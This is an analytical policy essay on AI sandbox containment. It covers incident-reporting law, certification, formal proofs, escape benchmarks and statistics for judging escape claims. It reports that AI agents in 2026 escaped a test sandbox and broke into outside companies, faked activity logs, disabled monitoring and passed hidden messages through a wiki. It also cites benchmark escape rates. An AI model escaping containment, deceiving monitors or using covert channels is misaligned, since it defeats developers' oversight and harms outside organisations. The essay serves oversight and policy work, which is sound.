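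A large developer has to publish and follow a frontier AI framework that describes how the developer manages catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model helps someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

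Three of the topics that a framework must cover bear on containment:

- how the developer protects the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that training produces) from unauthorised changes or transfer
- how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents
- how it manages catastrophic risk from its own internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight

A lab could probably cover all three topics without naming any component that keeps its models contained. Protecting the weights is not enough for containment, because a model can attack another company while its weights stay on the lab's servers. The internal-use topic is closer to containment, but a California Assembly analysis notes that the bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage these risks.

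Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. A specific promise about a sandbox is therefore binding, while a vague one exposes the developer to almost no risk of a penalty, much as in the SolarWinds rulings. SB 53 also makes it harder to weaken a promise quietly, as Microsoft did when it softened its Windows promise without recording the change in its revision history. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. But a lab may redact details to protect its cybersecurity, and the design of a sandbox is an obvious candidate for redaction.

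SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A lab that had tested its sandbox properly could rely on this exception, but a lab whose staff already knew that agents had been getting out would find that much harder.

The duties to publish are weakest for models that a lab doesn't release. A developer has to publish a safety report when it releases a new model, but lending the model to an outside tester doesn't count as a release. OpenAI never meant to release the main model in the July intrusion. For internal use, a large developer instead sends California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk, normally every three months. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a commentary from the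 Institute for Law & AI, Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn that duties of this kind give a company a reason to assess less if it has to report only what it assesses and the law sets no minimum for the assessment.

### Which failures California wants to hear about

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident.

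| Kind of incident | What has to happen | The July 2026 intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised weights | Somebody accesses, changes or takes the weights without permission, which results in death or injury | No known death or injury |
| Catastrophe | A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm | An autonomous cyberattack, but with far less harm than the law requires |
| Loss of control | The developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt |
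| Deception | A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Disputed |

In the online pharmacy example, the lab would probably have to report the escape under the loss-of-control rule, because Ana's medicine came late and she ended up in hospital. If the medicine had come on time, the same model could have escaped through the same flaw without triggering that rule. This is an odd result, because the state would have learned just as much about the sandbox from the harmless escape.

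### Whether the agents' conduct counted as deception

The deception category doesn't require injury, so it is the only one that could plausibly cover the July intrusion. Arnold and Llerena examined its conditions within days of OpenAI's announcement and found each uncertain.

They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI by getting around its restrictions and trying to pass a test with stolen answers. But the agents might also have just used every means they could find, and nobody outside OpenAI knew at the time whether the agents had hidden their actions. METR's investigation has since partly settled this by finding that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. It is now much easier to argue that the agents were deceptive than it was in July.

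The category excludes deception in a test "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads this exclusion as covering the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read it more narrowly, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking in a controlled environment, not to provoke deception or an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the wording better. Under the broader reading, a lab could avoid reporting almost any deception by a model during a test.

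The hardest condition to meet is that the incident shows a "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena point out that the intrusion caused limited financial loss and no injuries, far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and that most improvements in AI raise the potential for harm to some extent. However, the condition concerns what an incident reveals about future risk rather than how much damage it did. SB 53 lists autonomous cyberattacks and evasion of the developer's control as routes to catastrophe, and the agents did both. A regulator could reasonably decide either way, and the law doesn't define how large an increase must be to count as material.

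California officials decided that the duty to report didn't apply. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to cover every security incident at an AI company. Snow spoke before OpenAI and METR published their detailed findings, so the decision may have rested on incomplete facts. The California Assembly's background paper for the hearing, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), described the duty as covering only incidents that cause death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage, which leaves out the deception category.

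A later finding may fit the category better. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) describes OpenAI's disclosure in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If agents did this deceptively during ordinary work, the exclusion for tests wouldn't apply, though the state would still have to find a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

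### How much a report would have helped

A report to California has to contain only the incident's date, a short description, the reasons it qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The public can't obtain the report through a records request. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish an annual summary without company names. Hugging Face would therefore not have learned from a report that OpenAI's agents had broken in, unless the state had decided to warn it.

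An earlier report might have helped more. On 5 July, OpenAI discovered that its agents had taken over Artifactory, the service through which they later reached the internet. If that had been a reportable incident, California's deadline would have been 20 July, the day OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a reference for lab staff published by METR. That deadline would have been 8 July, three days before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

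But the RAISE Act doesn't take effect until January 2027, and according to Arnold and Llerena it defines a critical safety incident exactly as SB 53 does. Illinois's SB 315 uses the same definition. A shorter deadline doesn't affect incidents that the definition excludes. The New York and Illinois laws go further than California's in other ways. New York requires more detailed frameworks, and KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) describes the Illinois law as the first in the country to require outside safety auditors.

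California also relies on employees to report problems. SB 53 protects staff who work on these risks if they report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public. To be protected for reporting an escape that the lab doesn't have to report, an employee would need to show reasonable cause to believe it revealed such a danger.

The state has limited ways to check any of this. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The penalties apply only to large developers, so smaller ones face no fine under the law for failing to report an incident.

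### Europe's security goal and deadlines

The EU's AI Act applies to models trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. Article 55 requires companies that provide these models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The EU's Code of Practice explains how a company can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its Safety and Security chapter. Meta has not, so it must find another way to show that it complies.

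Signatories must set a security goal that names the attackers their defences should stop, including insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. The Code treats a model that tries to copy itself out of the lab as an insider threat. This is the closest any of these rules comes to requiring a threat model for containment. But the goal concerns access to the model and theft of it, so a lab might meet it while its agents attack other companies over the internet.

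The Code's reporting deadlines depend on the harm, as Kodama and Chen set out:

| Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Somebody's death | 10 days |
| Serious damage to property or the environment, or to people's health or fundamental rights | 15 days |

The July intrusion looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, a category that doesn't require anyone to have been hurt. Counting from 20 July, OpenAI would have had until 25 July to report it. A signatory must also send updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, then a final report on the root cause, the chain of events and the corrective measures. California would have required a report of only a few lines.

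Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies for breaking these rules. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

These duties may not apply to the models used in labs' most dangerous tests. The AI Act's definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. OpenAI could argue that this excludes its internal research model. The argument is weaker for the July intrusion as a whole, because GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, and Politico described one of the two models as publicly released.

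### The report on a German wiki

OpenAI also did not notice its agents using a dormant German-language wiki to pass messages to one another. They wrote about 18,000 posts there over two months in the spring of 2026. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. Reuters reported that the company's leaders had known for weeks.

OpenAI then sent the Commission an incident report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. A Commission spokesperson confirmed this but wouldn't say when the report had arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met any deadline. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has said which duty the report fell under. The agents stole nothing and caused no measurable harm, so none of the Code's four deadlines clearly applied.

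The report shows that a company may notify the EU about an incident that California's law doesn't cover. It is weaker evidence that the European system detects such incidents, since neither OpenAI's monitoring nor the AI Office found this one. A lab can't report an escape it hasn't noticed, so laws that require reporting also need to require monitoring.

### The voluntary approach in Washington

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. In June 2026, an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework works like a licensing system in practice, because the government has used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models temporarily.

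Early access to a model before its release may help the government find dangerous abilities, but it does little for containment during internal tests, when the July escape happened. In early November, the administration was still refusing to publish details of the framework, so it isn't clear whether participating labs have to report anything about their test environments.

Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services can accept a federal law or guidance document that is at least as strict in place of California's reporting rules. A lab that chose to follow such guidance would then violate California law by failing to meet it, even if the guidance were voluntary at the federal level.

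### Proposals for a wider duty

OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 on 21 August. It had opposed an earlier safety bill and supported SB 53 only after Newsom signed it. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company now wants developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose confidential information. It also wants stronger protections against models that circumvent a lab's own controls.

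Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI welcomed the request because many policymakers are still surprised that a model can be dangerous before its release. Pranav Dixit of Business Insider suggested, more cynically, that OpenAI advertises how capable its unreleased models are and then takes credit for restraining them. The definition is also narrow, covering the break-in at Hugging Face but not the earlier takeover of Artifactory, which harmed no outsider and would have been the more useful warning.

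OpenAI's September request to Congress goes further. It includes prompt written notice whenever a model circumvents security controls, according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026). That is nearly a direct duty to report containment failures. But it might not cover an incident in which no control blocked the model, such as a test where someone had left the internet connection on.

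Arnold and Llerena would require labs to report anything that could change the government's understanding of the risks, including unexpected behaviour and security failures. They argue that the law can require many reports if each is short and easy to produce. They would let an agency adjust the list over time and investigate when a report leaves questions open. The drawback is that labs would be less certain what they must report, at least until the agency had written its rules.

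The differences become clearer when each rule is applied to four incidents from 2026.

| Rule or proposal | Takeover of Artifactory in June | Break-in at Hugging Face | German wiki | Attacks from Irregular's tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Only if it counts as deception | No, according to the state | No | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Unclear | Probably, unless the research exclusion applies | OpenAI filed a report, on unstated grounds | Probably, on the same condition |
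| OpenAI's changes to SB 53 | No | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
| OpenAI's request to Congress | Yes | Yes | Depends on how the agents reached it | Only if it includes other companies' controls |
| Arnold and Llerena | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and government power to block risky training. An evaluator inside a lab could learn of an escape without waiting for the company to report it. The plan would also give the government much more control over research than a reporting rule does.

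In early September, the lawmakers who wrote the three state laws called for the leading labs to negotiate a safety pact that outsiders would verify. They argued that AI was advancing faster than governments could act. A pact could start sooner than a law, but a lab could refuse to join. When Dixit asked one Google DeepMind employee about slowing down, the employee doubted that xAI would ever do so voluntarily.

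*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, defends SB 53's basic approach. Companies know most about the technology, so the law leaves them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. The report argues that writing detailed rules too early could lock in bad policies, and that waiting too long could leave people unprotected. It also says California needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The July intrusion supports that point, because it was the most important incident of SB 53's first year and the law, which was meant to produce evidence, produced none about it.

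The policy group ARI had already raised a different objection in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), which was that SB 53 would give the government no emergency powers to respond even if it learned of an imminent catastrophe.

### Whether the rules favour large firms

OpenAI says its stricter security for training and testing has caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the technology executive Darren Kimura argues that smaller competitors may not be able to absorb such costs. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", in which companies shape regulation to serve themselves.

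This objection is strongest against rules that require constant monitoring or repeated outside tests, which cost a small lab a larger share of its budget. It is much weaker against a duty to send a short notice after an escape. SB 53 already exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue from writing a framework. That exemption carries a risk, because a small lab's agents can break into another company just as a large lab's can.

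### What has become law

California has passed two new laws since the July intrusion, but they cover the auditing of AI companies, not incident reporting. Governor Gavin Newsom signed them on 9 September, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). One sets criteria for recognising independent verification organisations, and the other creates a register of AI auditors. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, objected that California was building its own system while national and international standards were still developing.

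Nine days later, in *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), California Governor Newsom asked officials to consider adding a range of loss-of-control incidents to those companies must report. SB 53's annual review covers only the definitions of the models and companies that the law regulates. Changing the definition of a critical safety incident requires a new law.

The resulting recommendations, published on 18 November, would expand incident reporting and cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) adds that the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and could order an emergency shutdown. Companies would also need verified "risk-containment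 protocols", which the governor's office describes as a way to shut models down. A lab could meet that description without showing that its sandbox can contain a model.

Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with the legislature on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority". Legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026) reported that Newsom was planning an order to help state agencies prepare for new AI safety laws before they pass.

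## How outsiders can test or certify a containment claim

California now has criteria for recognising organisations that verify AI companies' safety measures, but a verifier also needs a way to check whether a sandbox can contain a model. It could test the sandbox against a written description, prove mathematically that part of it works, have a model attack it, or estimate the risk from the number of runs without an escape. A lab's sandbox could pass any one of these checks and still leave its models a way to escape.

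### Certification and the vendor's choice of scope

Governments certify operating systems under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. The vendor writes a Security Target, which describes the product, the threats it should resist, the conditions it relies on and its security functions. An approved laboratory tests the product against that document. A government body then reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate, which more than 20 countries recognise.

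Microsoft applied in December 2024 to have Windows 11, Windows Server 2025 and a related product certified by Spain's National Cryptologic Centre (CCN), part of the country's intelligence service. The laboratory, DEKRA, tested every security function under evaluation and found no deviation from the expected results, according to CCN's *Certification Report* (2026). CCN signed the certificate in November 2025.

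In the Security Target, Microsoft (2025) lists four main threats: an attacker who interferes with network traffic, one who eavesdrops on it, a compromised application that attacks the operating system, and someone with brief physical access to the machine. Windows must also let users keep their files private from one another, so the certificate is partly relevant to Ana's letters. Microsoft assumes that users and administrators are not hostile, but it does not rule out malicious software acting as a user, so DEKRA had to consider attacks by Ben's game but not by Ben himself.

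The certificate and Microsoft's promise to repair cover different things. Microsoft promises to defend the separation between virtual machines, but DEKRA tested no functions that concern it. The security target lists Hyper-V among the platforms outside the evaluated product and assumes that the platform is trustworthy. DEKRA did have to test address space layout randomization, which Microsoft calls a best-effort protection.

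For this scope, Microsoft copied the threats and assumptions from a US government profile for general-purpose operating systems, then added modules for wireless networks, Bluetooth and virtual private networks. Microsoft could choose the profile and modules, and none of those it chose covers virtual machines. CCN warns that for any threat outside the target, the results "do not guarantee any resistance".

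The testing was also fairly shallow. The profile requires only the lowest of the standard's five levels of vulnerability analysis. At that level, the laboratory searches public sources for possible flaws and checks whether an attacker with basic skills could use them. The profile does not require the laboratory to review the source code.

CCN (2025) states on the certificate that it applies only to a specific version in a specific configuration and carries no warranty. DEKRA evaluated Windows with the critical updates available on 1 July 2025. Installing the August update made a computer safer, but the computer was then no longer running the version DEKRA had tested. Microsoft also says in the security target that the document's contents "should not be interpreted to be a commitment".

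An AI lab could write a Security Target for a sandbox and name a hostile model as the main threat. The certificate would still mean little if the lab listed the security of the weak parts as an assumption. If OpenAI had described Artifactory as part of a trustworthy platform, a testing laboratory could have approved the containers without examining Artifactory, which was the way out. Certification is also slow. Microsoft waited more than 11 months for its certificate, whereas OpenAI's agents got through the rebuilt Artifactory in less than two days.

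### What a mathematical proof covers

Testing can reveal flaws but can't show that there are none. A proof can, within limits. The best-known example for an operating system is the proof of seL4, a microkernel, which is a kernel that does only the most basic work and leaves the rest to ordinary programs. Its developers wrote a precise specification and proved that the kernel's code does what the specification describes and nothing more. Software checks every step of the proof.

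For some configurations, the developers have also proved that the machine code matches the source code and that the kernel enforces isolation, which means one program can't read or change another's data without authorisation, or interfere with its access to the machine's resources.

The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional defect in the roughly 10,000 lines of verified code since the developers completed the first proof in 2009. They have found defects in unverified configurations, including those for multiple processor cores and for virtual machines on Intel-type processors. This contrast is good evidence that the proofs make a difference, because the verified and unverified configurations come from the same project and kernel.

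The proofs rest on assumptions, which the developers list in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*:

- The hardware works as the mathematical model describes, and nobody has tampered with it.
- About 340 lines of low-level code on Arm processors are correct, including the code that manages the processor's caches.
- About 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in the right initial state.
- Devices that access memory directly, without going through the processor, are absent or behave properly.
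- Secrets leak only through channels in the model, which leaves out timing. A program might still learn something from how long an operation takes.

These assumptions are a problem for AI labs, whose servers typically have many processor cores and graphics chips that access memory directly. Hardware can restrict which memory a device may reach, but according to seL4's *Verified Configurations*, none of the verified configurations accounts for this hardware yet. *The seL4 verification project*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, a research group working on the proofs, describes verification for several cores and protection against timing leaks as work in progress. A lab that ran seL4 on an ordinary AI server would get a carefully built kernel but could not claim the full proof.

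The operator also has to set the system up correctly. The kernel can't isolate two programs if the operator has given each permission to write to the other's memory. A proved kernel would not have closed the opening in OpenAI's environment either, because OpenAI deliberately let its agents send requests to Artifactory, and the kernel would have delivered those requests as specified.

### Setting a model to escape

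Researchers can also put a model in a container and tell it to get out. Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, of the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), introduced one such test, SandboxEscapeBench, in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026). In *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, AISI presented it as the first systematic test of this kind.

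The researchers put each container inside a virtual machine, so a model that escapes the container is still confined. They hide a short secret text in the virtual machine, outside the container, and a model succeeds if it retrieves it. They give the model a command line and tell it to escape, but don't tell it which weakness they have planted.

The 18 scenarios use known weaknesses: four in Kubernetes and related software, eight in how the container runs or the program that starts it, and six in the kernel or the container's separation from it. Experts rated each scenario's difficulty from 1 (a professional could solve it within ten minutes) to 5 (it would take one or two hours).

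Each model got five attempts at each scenario, or 90 in all. The first nine models could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) per attempt. After publication, the researchers tested newer models with up to 100 million tokens.

| Model | Tokens per attempt | Share of attempts that escaped |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.5 million | 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.5 million | 18% |
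| GPT-5.2 | 2.5 million | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 49% |
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 66% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 84% |

In the first round, the best models did well on the easy scenarios, succeeded in 40% of attempts at level 3 and never succeeded at levels 4 or 5. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced less than five months after releasing Opus 4.5, solved every scenario at least once. It failed 14 attempts, and it had crashed its own environment in all of them. Some of the improvement may come from the larger token budget, since more tokens also helped the earlier models.

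The escapes were cheap as well. Many of the original attempts cost about $1, so an attacker could afford a large number of them.

These scores measure the model rather than any lab's sandbox. The researchers planted a weakness in every container, so the 84% score is a reason to expect that a strong model will find a known weakness if a lab's container has one. It is not the chance that Mythos Preview would escape from a well-maintained container. Marchand and colleagues recommend treating an ordinary Docker container as insufficient by default. They also cite guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that a hypervisor should be the bare minimum.

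During development, models also found four unintended escape routes in the researchers' own configuration, including two through default login details in the virtual machine. The researchers closed them. A lab could easily make the same kind of mistake, and a test that contains only planned weaknesses would not reveal it.

To check a particular claim, an outsider would have to run a strong model against the lab's actual environment. Few outsiders can access that environment, even through a bug bounty.

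### How much a clean record proves

Suppose an inspector gets that access, runs a model 300 times and sees no escape. Let p be the chance of an escape in a single run. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no escape in n runs is

(1 − p)^n

The higher p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

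(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the bound is

p ≈ 3/n

With 300 clean runs, the upper bound on the escape rate is 3/300, or 1%. If the lab then runs the model 10,000 times, a 1% escape rate would mean about 100 escapes. The true rate could be far lower, or even zero, but 300 runs can't establish that. The inspector would need 30,000 clean runs to lower the bound to one expected escape in 10,000 runs.

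Anthropic's incidents show how easily a small sample can miss a problem. InfoQ (2026) reported that the three incidents Anthropic first found had occurred in six test runs. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 runs, so the rate was about 1 in 23,500. An inspector who picked 300 of those runs at random would have had a 99% chance of missing all six. All the incidents came from tests built by Irregular, so an inspector who checked only other tests would have found nothing, however many runs they checked.

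SandboxEscapeBench also shows that a lab can't carry a clean record over to its next model. The first models tested each made about 25 attempts in total at the benchmark's five scenarios at levels 4 and 5. A model with no successes in 25 attempts could still have a success rate of up to about 12%, and that limit applies only to the same model with the same budget. Mythos Preview later solved all five scenarios.

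### Attempts that learn from each other

The 3/n rule assumes that one run doesn't affect the next and that every run has the same chance of an escape. Attackers try to learn from their failures, which would make the first assumption false. The second is often false because some targets are much weaker than others.

Suppose an attacker's first attempt succeeds 0.1% of the time. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts depends heavily on how those attempts are related:

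| How the attempts are related | Chance of at least one success in 100 |
|---|---|
| They are independent | 9.5% |
| One target in 1,000 always gives way and the others never do, and the attacker keeps trying the same target | 0.1% |
| The attacker learns, so each failure adds 0.1 percentage points to the next attempt's chance | 99.5% |

An inspector who measured only first attempts would see the same 0.1% in all three cases.

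In Anthropic's figures, prompt injection succeeded about 0.1% of the time with a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of success, the rate after 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.999^100, or 9.5%. The attackers did worse than that even though they could adapt. One explanation is that some targets resisted almost every attack, which would have outweighed whatever the attackers learned.

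Rounding could also explain the difference. If "about 0.1%" means anything from 0.05% to 0.15%, independent attempts would give an overall success rate between 5% and 14%. Anthropic's result falls within that range, so the figures don't show whether adapting helped these attackers. Even so, a success rate of one in a thousand per attempt can become one in twenty when an attacker keeps trying.

The average success rate can also be low even when one method nearly always works. In Anthropic's staged test on an employee, one prompt worked in 24 of 25 runs. An attacker who finds such a prompt can keep using it, so the average across all possible prompts no longer matters much.

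The 3/n rule is even less reliable when agents cooperate. OpenAI's agents left each other messages in Artifactory, so a discovery by one could help the rest. A thousand runs that share a message store are closer to one long attempt than to a thousand separate ones. An inspector could isolate the runs from each other to make the rule valid, but would then be testing a safer setup than the one the lab uses.

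### Who does the checking

Microsoft sponsored its own Windows evaluation, but the Spanish government approved the testing laboratory and reviewed its work. Outside checks of AI labs rarely have such oversight. The AI lab usually decides whom to invite and what they may see, and it may not invite back an evaluator that criticises it too harshly.

Government institutes don't depend on the labs for money, but they need access to the labs' models. The UK's AI Security Institute has published 18 scenarios that anyone can run and keeps another set private, which makes it harder for developers to train a model on the test. The institute's public status did not prevent its own agents from going outside their instructions in July 2026.

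Private evaluators have faced more questions about their independence. METR, which investigated the Hugging Face intrusion, says it takes no money from frontier model developers. But *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee had also recently left for METR.

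Some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. Companies and safety officials answer that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked at a lab are well suited to evaluate its models. Someone who has never worked with such systems might not have recognised Artifactory as the weak point, but the public has more reason to trust a finding if people without ties to the lab can check the evidence.

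The proposed alternatives also have conflicts. The White House prefers that the industry police itself. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese labs review each other's models, which would give the work to experts but show competitors each other's secrets. OpenAI has proposed a voluntary system for publicly reporting incidents, with outside auditors for the more complex cases. Henry Papadatos, who directs the organisation SaferAI, told Curi that such efforts are good but depend only on the companies' goodwill.

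A lab can rely less on evaluators it has chosen by publishing its code. Anthropic has published the software that runs Claude Code's sandbox, so anyone can look for flaws in it. But published code doesn't show how a lab has configured its private test environments, and the incidents at Irregular came from a wrong setting.

Labs can also use their own models as testers, which may be the only affordable way to make tens of thousands of attempts. The results depend heavily on which model they use. In an Anthropic test described in Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human*, Mythos Preview turned known crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks in 181 of 250 trials, while Claude Opus 4.6 did so in only two. The test left out Firefox's sandbox, so it doesn't measure escapes. But an outside evaluator with access only to the older model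 would have badly underestimated what the newer one could do.

A sandbox test also requires the model to keep trying to escape. In SandboxEscapeBench, GPT-5.2 stopped before using its full budget in 92% of its failed attempts, and its output often cited a lack of authorisation. A table of results doesn't distinguish attempts the model abandoned from those the sandbox blocked, so an outsider needs the full record of each run as well as the number of escapes.

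## What a containment commitment should state and who should set it

An inspector needs a written claim to test, and AI labs have published few that are precise enough. OpenAI, for example, hasn't said publicly which boundaries it considers critical. As a starting point, a lab could copy the named boundaries and short goals Microsoft uses for Windows almost unchanged, but a promise to repair flaws would protect people much less in AI containment than it does in Windows.

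### Where the Windows model stops working

The difference is how many computers a repair can still protect. If n computers have the flaw, attackers have already reached a share r of them, and each break-in costs h, the update can prevent losses of up to

(1 − r) × n × h

If an attack costs $1,000 per computer and attackers have already compromised 1% of a million computers, the update could prevent $990 million of a possible $1 billion in losses. With a one-off test environment, there is only one system to repair, and once a model has escaped from it, the repair prevents none of the loss from that escape.

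After a model escapes, the lab can still limit the damage by stopping it before it does harm. OpenAI's agents got back onto the internet on 8 July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face from 11 July, so OpenAI had about three days to stop them. Lu (2026) points out in *Safe AI Evaluation* that a shutdown can't necessarily undo a change to another organisation's system or recall information that an agent has sent out. The time a lab needs to stop a run therefore matters more than the time it needs to repair the sandbox.

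Lu also wants organisations with few resources to be able to share test environments. Sharing would make repairs more valuable because each fix would protect every user, though a single mistake could also expose them all. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* reported that Meta, like Anthropic, had traced attacks on real systems to tests run by Irregular.

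The attacker inside a lab's sandbox also keeps getting stronger, because the lab regularly replaces the model with a more capable one. OpenAI wrote that its old controls reflected its "understanding of the threat at the time". Its investigation showed that the threat depends on more than which model is running. Agents that could reason for longer were more likely to join the message exchange in Artifactory. In a later experiment, the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products reduced a model's tendency to attack infrastructure, and the largest reduction was more than 100-fold. On 19 July, agents running on a different model regained administrator access to Artifactory with material earlier agents had left there.

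Evidence about monitoring also goes out of date. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reported that several properties that let monitors catch a model's bad behaviour are weakening.

Microsoft writes the code for Windows, customers run it, and researchers such as Forshaw can test it by attacking their own copies. An AI lab often does all of this itself and holds the only records. It also decides what is safe enough. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the July intrusion. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) reports that they could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data.

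Finally, Microsoft makes most of the software that enforces its Windows boundaries, while a lab builds its sandbox partly from products whose makers never promised that they would contain anything. *What Happened Between OpenAI and Hugging Face?* (2026), by the security company Rapid7, lists build systems, testing software and package stores among the products that can become part of the boundary. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026), a paper on how models obtain test answers, reports that OpenAI's isolation failed first between the sandboxes, so a lab that watched only the outer boundary would have missed the first failure.

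### What the lab would have to write down

A lab could address these problems in a commitment with ten fields: the boundary, its goal, the assumed attacker, the dependencies, the evidence, the power to stop a run, repair, disclosure, the bounty's scope and an expiry rule. This template combines the platform vendors' practice with lessons from the 2026 failures. Several published proposals cover parts of it, but no standards body has adopted it.

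Some of those proposals predate the failures. *Boxing AIs*, by Segerie and Feuillade-Montixi, suggested a checklist of precautions for training and testing risky models. *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a report by the industry group Frontier Model Forum, described how developers implement safeguards and assess their effectiveness.

Government guidance became more specific after July. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for training and testing highly capable agents. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, called it the most detailed federal guidance on securing sandboxes during model tests. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), published in November, covers tests with reduced safeguards.

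A containment commitment should name each boundary and state its goal as a result that an outsider could check against the records. "Highly isolated" doesn't describe such a result, and "no direct internet access" is too narrow, because it remained true while OpenAI's agents were online. Prasakis gives better examples of goals for the boundaries with the host and the internet, such as keeping an agent from attacking outsiders. OpenAI's experience suggests adding a third boundary between agents' sandboxes.

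The goal of a containment commitment shouldn't depend on why an agent crossed the boundary. NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one where agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's controls. They count an action caused by a prompt injection as instructed. That distinction may help investigators find the cause, but a company whose server the agent attacked suffers the same loss either way.

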